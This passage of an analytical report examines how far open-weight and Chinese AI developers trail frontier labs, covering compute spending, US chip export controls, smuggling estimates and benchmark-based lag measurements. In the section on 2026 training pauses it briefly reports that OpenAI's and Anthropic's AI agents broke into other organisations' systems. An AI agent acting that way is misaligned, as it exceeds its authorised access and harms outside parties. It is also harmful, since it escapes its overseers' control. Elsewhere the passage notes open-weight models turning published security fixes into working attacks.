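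A leader can use its stronger models for defence before weaker ones catch up. Pilz and colleagues think this could work in cybersecurity, where a leader's model might find and help repair software flaws before others can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, because even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

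## Scarce compute and restricted access as brakes on followers

Followers can borrow ideas, train on a leader's outputs and wait for costs to fall, but they still need chips to build a model. To copy a particular model, they also need access to it. The US government limits which chips Chinese developers can buy, and leading developers withhold some models and abilities from most customers.

### How much less compute followers have

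Epoch AI compared Anthropic with MiniMax and Zhipu AI using press reports for Anthropic and stock market filings for the other two. The table extends MiniMax's nine months of accounts and Zhipu's six months to a full year.

| Spending on compute, 2025 | Anthropic | MiniMax | Zhipu AI | Anthropic as a multiple of the other two combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | $4.1 billion | $189 million | $366 million | 7 |
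| Serving customers | $2.7 billion | $51 million | $18 million | 39 |
| Total | $6.8 billion | $240 million | $384 million | 11 |

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, do not pool their chips, so each faces a larger gap than the combined figure suggests. Anthropic spent about 28 times as much as MiniMax and 18 times as much as Zhipu. Its true spending may have been higher, since Epoch AI assumed total costs of $9.7 billion and Anthropic's later prospectus implies about $12.7 billion.

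Chip counts show a similar pattern. Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a 2022 model) that would have the same rated speed. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI's other estimates imply that all of China had about 2 million, shared among many companies.

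Export controls explain only part of the gap. At the rates in the table, MiniMax and Zhipu spent just over $1 billion a year on everything, including staff. They could not have matched Anthropic's compute even if they had been free to buy any chip. The controls matter more for companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which can afford far more chips.

### Why total compute matters more than training compute

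Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute (the compute used to train one model) between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. It lacks the data to track developers' total compute, which also covers experiments, abandoned runs, synthetic data and serving customers. It guesses that the gap in total compute has changed little.

A follower can match a leader's training run by devoting a larger share of its chips to training. Suppose a leader has a million chips, a follower has 100,000, and each uses 50,000 to train its main model. The leader has 950,000 chips left for everything else and the follower has 50,000, a ratio of 19 to 1. The leader can therefore test many more ideas for its next model and serve many more customers.

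Developers use much of their compute for work other than final training runs. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and final training runs usually take up a minority of a developer's research compute. A compute shortage can also limit sales. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot paused new subscriptions when its servers neared capacity.

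### The export controls now in force

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. By the end of November 2026, the main rules were these:

- American companies may not sell their most advanced chips to China.
- They can apply for licences to sell some less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200. Under the January 2026 rule in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of each product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of shipments to customers in the United States.
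- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere outside the United States, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.
- Since 19 November 2026, they also need one to supply any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power.

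The earlier rules let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and the last rule closes that gap. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the limit equals about 750 H100s. That would be enough for DeepSeek's main reinforcement learning runs for R1, which used 512 chips, but it is a tiny fraction of the frontier developers' totals.

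The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) adds that the limit applies to linked data centres as a group and covers foreign companies that train models for Chinese companies. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt. Data centres already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence too, because US officials think buyers there are more likely to pass chips on to China.

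Licensed sales have also been unreliable. The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, but China then restricted imports. In November 2026, Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) reported a halt in shipments of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200.

### Smuggled and rented chips

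The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that about 24% of China's AI computing power in 2026 comes from overseas rental and about 22% from smuggling, according to *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Mint.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. This share is higher than the Institute for Progress's 22% partly because Epoch AI leaves out chips rented abroad. Excluding them would raise the Institute's figure to 29%.

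Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from how many chips left legal supply chains and from how many chips Chinese dealers sold. Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Investigators may have detected anywhere from 10% to 80% of the trade, so the 90% range for the total is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade statistics give separate evidence of smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

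Enforcement has been thin. The United States had eight export-control officers abroad in 2025 and plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. According to an indictment, an officer who came to inspect Nvidia servers in a Southeast Asian warehouse saw dummy machines fitted with stickers from the real ones. The new rental rule could increase smuggling, because some data centres that served only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to send their chips to China.

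### What the controls do to the lag

The formula that converts a compute gap into a lag gives a rough estimate. If a follower loses a share *s* of its compute, its lag grows by

ln(1/(1 − s))/ln(c × e) years,

where *c* and *e* are again the yearly growth in compute and efficiency. With compute growing three- to fivefold and efficiency three- to sixfold, losing the 24% that China rents abroad would add between 1 and 1.5 months. Losing smuggled chips as well would add a total of 2 to 3.5 months. For comparison, Mint puts the present American lead at roughly six months.

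The effect on a particular company could be larger. One that rented half its compute abroad would fall back by about 2.5 to 4 months. American developers could also widen the gap by renting the chips that Chinese customers had to give up.

These losses add to the lag once, but slower growth in compute adds to it every year, so in the long run the number of chips China can make matters more than any single rule.

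### China's own chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Somala, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower. Its newest, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as an H100. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

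Memory is the main limit on China's production of AI chips. Fast AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory circuits placed beside the processor. Chinese companies make little of it, so Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Somala expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

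By then, slow processors will matter more. Export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so its best factories fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as Nvidia's supplier does. Somala expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

If Huawei were China's only source of new chips, the country's compute would grow about 1.4-fold in 2026. If that rate continued while the leader's compute tripled each year, China's lag would increase by three to four months a year. This is a pessimistic case for China, because it has other chipmakers and smuggling will probably continue.

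The gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is smaller for running finished models, where speed often depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory than on how quickly it calculates. On Somala's assumed prices, the two companies' chips offer about the same memory speed per dollar. Chinese developers could therefore serve customers with domestic chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. They may already do some training on domestic chips too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training of its V4 model, but Huawei did not say which part.

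### Is scarcity holding Chinese developers back?

Some Chinese developers think they are losing ground. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI has said that "the truth may be that the gap is actually widening". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for quite some time because large training clusters are expensive. He also thought China could match or beat the United States in making practical AI cheap and widely available.

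Tang may have meant a gap in capability, which can widen while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has too.

Others argue that scarcity has made Chinese developers more inventive. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland, says that Chinese companies responded to export restrictions by innovating. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says the chip shortage probably encouraged many of the methods that Chinese developers have since published, such as DeepSeek's GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1.

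A developer with few chips gains a lot from any method that saves compute. A leader may prefer familiar methods, because a failed experiment on its largest training run would be very expensive. But the leader can also run many more small experiments and adopt any method that a follower publishes.

Scarcity may also change what followers try to build. Chan told Congress that limited compute and capital are among the reasons Chinese companies concentrate on efficient models, wide adoption and robotics. They can succeed at these while remaining behind the frontier.

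### Models that followers cannot use

Leaders can slow imitation by deciding who may use a model and for what. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so a follower cannot collect its answers to train on. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra more widely but withholds its most advanced cyber functions from most users. A follower can train on Astra's answers to copy its general skills, but Astra will refuse its requests for advanced cyberattacks.

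A follower that can't train on a leader's outputs still knows that an ability exists, but to reproduce it, the follower has to create its own practice tasks and have its own model attempt them, both of which take compute. Scarce chips and restricted access therefore reinforce each other. If training on a leader's outputs saves a follower three quarters of the compute it would otherwise need, losing all of that saving would add about five to eight months to its lag. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the follower could still train on the outputs of older or open-weight models.

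Recent lags fit this account but do not prove it. Open-weight models trail by more in cyber capabilities than they do overall. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts them seven months behind, about as far as in cyber, on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, an ability that leaders have little reason to withhold. The longer lag in cyber may therefore have other causes.

Restricted access also makes a lead more valuable to the chosen customers. Suppose a leader builds a model that finds flaws in software, and a follower needs six months to match it. If the leader sells the model to everyone, attackers get it at the same time as defenders. Limiting it to selected software companies gives them up to six months to repair their products before attackers can use a comparable model. A partner could also use the model to get ahead of competitors that lack it, so whoever decides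 on access also decides which companies or governments share in the lead. By restricting access, the developer gives up sales and user data.

Some of this protection has already weakened. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. This is easier than discovering an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is.

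### When followers close their own models

Followers also use one another's open-weight models. DeepSeek's distilled models, for example, started from Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing its models, other developers would have to start from another model or train their own.

Companies have moved both towards and away from open models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that outside developers would help improve them. By April 2026, Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next models closed at first and offer open versions eventually. Alibaba had also begun to favour closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, opened its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success with R1.

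A follower that keeps its model's weights private can charge for access without competing against free copies. This slows other followers, but it may also protect the company from larger rivals, who can't study the weights.

Open-weight models can also fall further behind because a developer stops releasing its weights, even if no developer becomes less capable. For example, if the best open-weight developer is four months behind the frontier and starts keeping its new models closed, and the next best is seven months behind, the open-weight lag will soon approach seven months. Open-weight developers are not necessarily short of compute, either. Meta had about 50% more than xAI at the end of 2025.

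### What could overturn Epoch AI's judgement

Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference through efficiency, borrowed ideas and distillation. It thought the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much over the next two to three years, but was less certain about the longer term. It described its evidence as limited.

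Large chip exports could change this quickly. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips would also more than double the stock China had at the end of 2025. American policy could move either way. A White House adviser has threatened tighter controls, but The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China considers the November rule a breach of its understandings with the United States and has warned of countermeasures.

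Electricity could also become a tighter limit than chips. Kyle Dotterrer, an army researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, notes that China has more than twice America's generating capacity and is adding to it 15 times as fast. If American developers could not power all their chips, their advantage in chips would matter less.

Another breakthrough as large as reasoning models would overturn Epoch AI's judgement only if it helped followers much more than leaders, or if leaders were slow to adopt it. The clearest counterexample to that judgement would be a developer that matched the best current models across many tasks with a tenth of a leader's total compute.

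## The measured lag between frontier and followers since 2020

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones, because anyone can test an open-weight model and its release date is public. Open-weight developers took about two years to match GPT-3 in size and 14 to 16 months to match GPT-4 in capability. Since mid-2024, the best new open-weight models have mostly arrived one to eight months after the first closed model of the same capability.

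### Matching GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. Ben Cottier's 2022 study traced how other developers reproduced it. Meta released OPT-175B, an open-weight model of the same size, 23 months after GPT-3, according to release dates collected by Epoch AI. The BigScience project followed with BLOOM in July 2022. Epoch AI estimates that OPT-175B took about 40% more compute to train than GPT-3, and BLOOM about 20% more, so neither developer saved compute by following OpenAI.

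These dates show when others published models as large as GPT-3, but those models may not have been as capable. Companies that kept their models private may have caught up sooner.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that open models took about 16 months to match it, when Meta released Llama 3.1-405B. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the lag at 14 months because it counts DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, as matching GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and GPT-4 scored 126, a difference that is not statistically significant.

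Meta and DeepSeek reached GPT-4's level with very different amounts of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3.1-405B used nearly twice as much as GPT-4, while DeepSeek-V2 used about a twentieth as much. The figure for GPT-4 is rough because OpenAI has not published one.

### How the index works

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the ECI because any single one soon becomes too easy. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model with capability *C*:

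expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%, and the slope *α* is how sharply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from all the scores it has collected.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 158 would score 83%, so the benchmark easily separates them. Models at 170 and 178 would score 98.2% and 99.6%, so Epoch AI would need a harder benchmark to tell them apart.

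The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI scores only models with results on at least four benchmarks. When it launched the index, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete, as measured by METR, which evaluates AI systems. If that still holds, a leader eight points ahead can complete tasks about three times as long as the follower can.

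Epoch AI recalculates every score when it adds new data, so a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150.0 in the August 2026 edition and 152 in the later edition shown on Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page, so a difference of a point or two between editions means little.

On a chart of scores over time, the vertical distance between leader and follower is the capability gap, and the horizontal distance is the calendar lag. Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best open-weight model then available and finding the last day when the frontier was no better.

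### Average lags since 2023

Epoch AI reported an average lag of about three months (3.5 in its methodology notes) and an average gap of 7 points for January 2023 to October 2025. The 90% confidence intervals are wide, at 1.1 to 5.3 months for the lag and 0 to 14 points for the gap. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points (interval 7 to 11).

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random samples of its benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model can therefore count as level even when the leader is very probably better. Requiring a higher score outright would make the lag six months, which is more consistent with the 8-point gap. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has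 gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate it would take about seven months to gain 8 points.

Epoch AI calls the new lag slightly larger than the old one, but the two averages are not quite comparable, because the first is taken over capability levels and the second over days. If open-weight developers take 14 months to reach one level and two months to reach each of the next ten, the average over levels is 3.1 months, even though they spent more than a year below the first level. An average over days would give that year more weight.

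The 2024 study is even harder to compare. It put open models about a year behind, and the later study put them three months behind. The two cover overlapping periods and use different methods, so the difference between their figures may not mean that the lag shrank. The older study relied on individual benchmarks, where the lag ranged from six months on GPQA to 20 months on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Both studies include the long wait for an open model to match GPT-4, but that wait has much less influence on the later figure, which is an average over capability levels.

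### The lag from one release to the next

The lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases a better model, and then it drops at once. The table covers ten models, each the best open-weight model when it came out. It uses Epoch AI's August 2026 scores and the stricter definition of catching up, so each lag runs from the release of the first closed model with at least the same score. The last column gives each open-weight model's distance from the best model on the day of its release.

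| Open-weight model | Release | Score | First closed model at that level | Lag | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 124.6 | GPT-4 | 13.8 months | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 months | 1.0 points |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini | 3.4 months | 9.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 months | 3.0 points |
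| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1 | 5.3 months | 5.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 months | 6.6 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 6.9 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 7.6 points |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 months | 10.5 points |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 months | 5.2 points |

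DeepSeek-V2 trailed the frontier by nearly 14 months but only three points, while DeepSeek-V3 trailed by only 3.4 months but three times as many points. The difference arose because the frontier sped up. It rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4's release, then by more than 12 points between the launches of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and o1 in December.

The frontier barely moved during that first year, so the 14 to 16 months that open-weight developers took to match GPT-4 are closer to a catch-up time than to an ordinary lag. That is a long time to reach a nearly fixed target, but in 2023 many of these developers were new to the field and had little compute.

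Llama 3.1-405B matched the frontier, within the margin of error, for about seven weeks in summer 2024. DeepSeek-R1 came almost as close in January 2025. The lag has been longer since then, averaging 5.8 months for the last six models in the table, compared with 1.9 months for the three from July 2024 to January 2025. However, the most recent model in the table has the shortest lag since R1.

Each of these lags is uncertain because the scores are uncertain. Kimi K3's score has a 90% interval of 154.7 to 159.7. Even if the leaders' scores were exact, Kimi K3 would have trailed by 7.1 months at the bottom of that range and 2.8 months at the top.

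Another index shows the opposite trend. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb applied almost the same definition to scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models:

| Open-weight model | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 9.8 months | 3.4 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 2.2 months | 8.5 months |
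| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 3.4 months | 6.9 months |

These followers moved much closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index but fell further behind on the ECI. The Artificial Analysis index is built around today's hardest benchmarks, and older models score too low on them to be ranked reliably. This may explain part of the difference between the indexes for DeepSeek-V3, but not for the two models from 2026. Because two reputable indexes show opposite trends, they are weak evidence that leads either grow or shrink.

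### The United States and China

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is American. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025 the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by an average of seven months, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. It counted models within one point of each other as equal and averaged the lag over days. The lag reached 14 months in May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4.

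This lag is about twice the open-weight lag for nearly the same period, even though most leading Chinese models are open-weight. The two differ partly because the open-weight figure includes American models such as Llama 3.1-405B, which briefly closed the gap when no Chinese model had. The averaging method probably explains some of the rest.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 cut the lag to 4.4 months in July 2026, near the minimum of the earlier range. It also outscored the best models from Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 154.3 and xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 153.9 that month, which put both about seven months behind the frontier. Google DeepMind's best score was 154.6, from a model it had released in February. The intervals overlap, so Kimi K3 may not have been better, but all three companies have far more chips than Moonshot probably has. Only OpenAI and Anthropic therefore held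 the American lead over China in July 2026, and more compute had not been enough for other American companies to share it.

### Cyber capabilities and other single fields

How far followers trail depends on the kind of work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which it considered the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at the time. On short, narrow tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. On cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In earlier internal tests, AISI had found open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind.

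A lag of four to seven months could still leave GLM-5.2 far behind the best models of June 2026, because a jump at the frontier widens the capability gap immediately, while the lag grows only as time passes without followers catching up. AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in cyber capability that April, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber at its release, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

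In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a cyber lag of six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so this figure is not evidence that followers had fallen further behind since June.

On Epoch AI's furniture test, which uses 60 photographs, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. At that average pace, the open-weight models' lag of about seven months corresponds to about 36 percentage points, so even a lag this short can mean that open-weight models usually fail at a task the best model usually completes.

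Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier's performance within a year.

The main published figures are:

| Period or date | Follower | Leader | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | OPT-175B | GPT-3 | 23 months | Release dates of models of equal size |
| 2023–2024 | Open models | GPT-4 | 16 months | Epoch AI's 2024 study |
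| January 2023 – October 2025 | Best open-weight model | Best model | 3 to 3.5 months | ECI, averaged over capability levels |
| 2023 – end of 2025 | Best Chinese model | Best American model | 7 months | ECI, averaged over days |
| January – May 2026 | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) | ECI, averaged over days |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 4 to 7 months | AISI's cyber tests |
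| September 2026 | Open-weight models | Closed models | about 7 months | Epoch AI's furniture test |
| October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI's cyber index |

### How often the leader changes

Among the leaders, first place changes much faster. GPT-4 topped the ECI for about a year after its release. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

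These changes are between models, including models from the same company. According to the scores behind the count, three firms accounted for all 17 changes up to June 2026. In eight of them, one OpenAI model overtook another. In the other nine, OpenAI took the lead four times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice.

OpenAI held first place about 80% of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, Anthropic 15% and Google DeepMind 5%. Google's two spells at the top lasted 16 and 23 days. A customer who always wanted the best model would have switched models about every seven weeks, but could have stayed with OpenAI for up to seven months at a time.

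Some of the changes in the lead may not be real, because the margin of error on each score is several points. Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, and Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8. Yet the leading firms have clearly stayed close. Anthropic was less than two months behind OpenAI when it released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

Turnover seems to have continued. Globaia, a website that charts global trends, counted 12 changes of the leading firm between GPT-4's release and November 2026, three more than in the scores up to June. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in November with 174 points.

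### Did the pauses of 2026 let followers close in?

If the leaders stop and the followers do not, the lag should shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic partly tested this in 2026, when both paused some of their training after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI paused training its most capable models with tools.

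Pauses of a few weeks are too short to stand out in these data. At 14 points a year, a leader that stopped completely for two weeks would lose about half a point, while the margin of error on a recent model's score is two or three points. The leader would have to stop for about two months to lose that much. The pauses were also only partial, and other developers kept training.

Timing also makes the effect of the pauses hard to measure. A model that OpenAI released in September had mostly finished training before them, and any delay would appear months later and be hard to separate from decisions about when to launch. Followers could even lose a little from a pause, because they would have no new release from the leader to copy.

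The published frontier rose from 162.5 points in June to 174 in November, about twice the usual pace, although the two figures come from different editions of the index. METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to Globaia's summary of METR's report, the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

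The pauses may still have had an effect. METR measured a trend over about a year, in which a pause of a few weeks would barely register, and Anthropic might have progressed even faster without pausing. Testing for an effect would require the dates when each developer trained its models, as well as internal scores and several follower releases from both before and after the pause. METR saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

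### Growth, decay or a steady lag

The record since mid-2024 fits a fairly steady lag better than a growing or vanishing one. If leads had been compounding strongly, the lag should have kept growing after 2025, but on the ECI it did not. Open-weight models last drew level with the leaders in 2024, whereas followers should by now be overtaking them, or at least drawing level more often, if leads had been eroding.

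The time needed to match a leading model fell between 2020, when GPT-3 was released, and 2024. But this comparison rests on only two cases, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the evidence for GPT-3 is about model size rather than capability.

A steady lag is also hard to distinguish from a steady gap in points, because the frontier has advanced at a nearly constant rate since June 2024. Between March 2023 and June 2024, it rose by only about 3 points a year, so a 3-point gap like DeepSeek-V2's meant a lag of about a year. At the later rate of 14 points a year, even a 7-point gap means a lag of only six months. The lag could therefore fall from over a year to about half a year without followers getting any closer in capability.

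The lag in time and the gap in points would change differently if the leaders sped up permanently. Suppose the frontier doubled its pace to 28 points a year, starting from a 7-point gap and a six-month lag. If followers kept the same lag, as the model of a settled lead predicts, the gap would grow to 14 points. If they kept the same gap, the lag would fall to three months. If they continued at their old pace, the lag would stay at six months for the first six months, then grow by half a month every month.

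METR's finding may be the start of such an acceleration, but it is uncertain. When METR included models from other companies, the speed-up fell from about twofold to 1.4-fold, perhaps because Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and some of its rapid progress since then was catching up.

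## What the measured lag leaves out

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to six months in early 2026, depending on how strictly Epoch AI defined catching up. That range does not account for the choice of tests, unreleased models or the amount of work each side can do. Most of these omissions make followers look closer than they are, though some make them look further behind.

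### Public and private tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark. A developer may accidentally train a model on them, because copies circulate online, or deliberately train it on similar questions. Either can raise the model's score more than it improves the model's general ability. A private benchmark reduces this risk because its owner does not publish the questions.

An analysis from the first half of 2026 compared how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones. For each benchmark, the researchers chose a series of scores, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model reaching each score and the first open-weight model doing so. From about 110 such measurements, they found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private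 ones. Both lags had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

The private figure may be too high. Evaluators often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty installation there can lower a model's scores without anyone noticing. Benchmark owners also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances of a lucky high score. The private set included all the reasoning benchmarks, so the figure may just reflect that followers are weaker at reasoning.

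Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests, and says its estimate may therefore understate the lag. But its index already includes some private tests, such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, so doubling the estimate would overcorrect.

### Government evaluations

American and British government evaluators have compared the same Chinese models with older closed ones. The table sets their results beside the developers' own claims:

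| Evaluator | Follower | Tests | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Chosen by DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Zhipu AI | GLM-5.2 | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | at most 2 months |
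| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

The CAISI results come from CAISI (2026) and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and the British results come from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The two assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ by six months, but the scores behind both could be correct. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report, while CAISI fixed its set in advance and included two whose questions DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen. Fixing the set in advance matters because CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the comparison. CAISI also ran the model on its own cloud servers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so poor hosting is unlikely to explain the longer lag it found.

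The difference between public and private tests is clear in software engineering. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of real programming problems, and PortBench is CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another language:

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 61% |
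| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |

GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36 behind on the private one. Some of the difference between these gaps may come from the tasks, since rewriting a whole program is different work from fixing a single fault.

On CAISI's overall scale, a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve it about 7% of the time.

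A small percentage gap between models can amount to months of lag, so other comparisons from the same year that suggest near parity are a poor guide to time. In April, Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported a 2.7% gap between the best American and Chinese models. Inc. Russia later cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of about 3%, down from 9% in May. On the ECI, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 scored only 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro in April, yet it was at least five months behind, because the top score takes that long to rise by a few per cent.

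### Models that outsiders cannot test

Epoch AI can score only models with enough public results, so its index omits models that companies haven't released. The true lag is the published lag, plus the time between when the leader has a model and when it releases it, minus the equivalent time for the follower.

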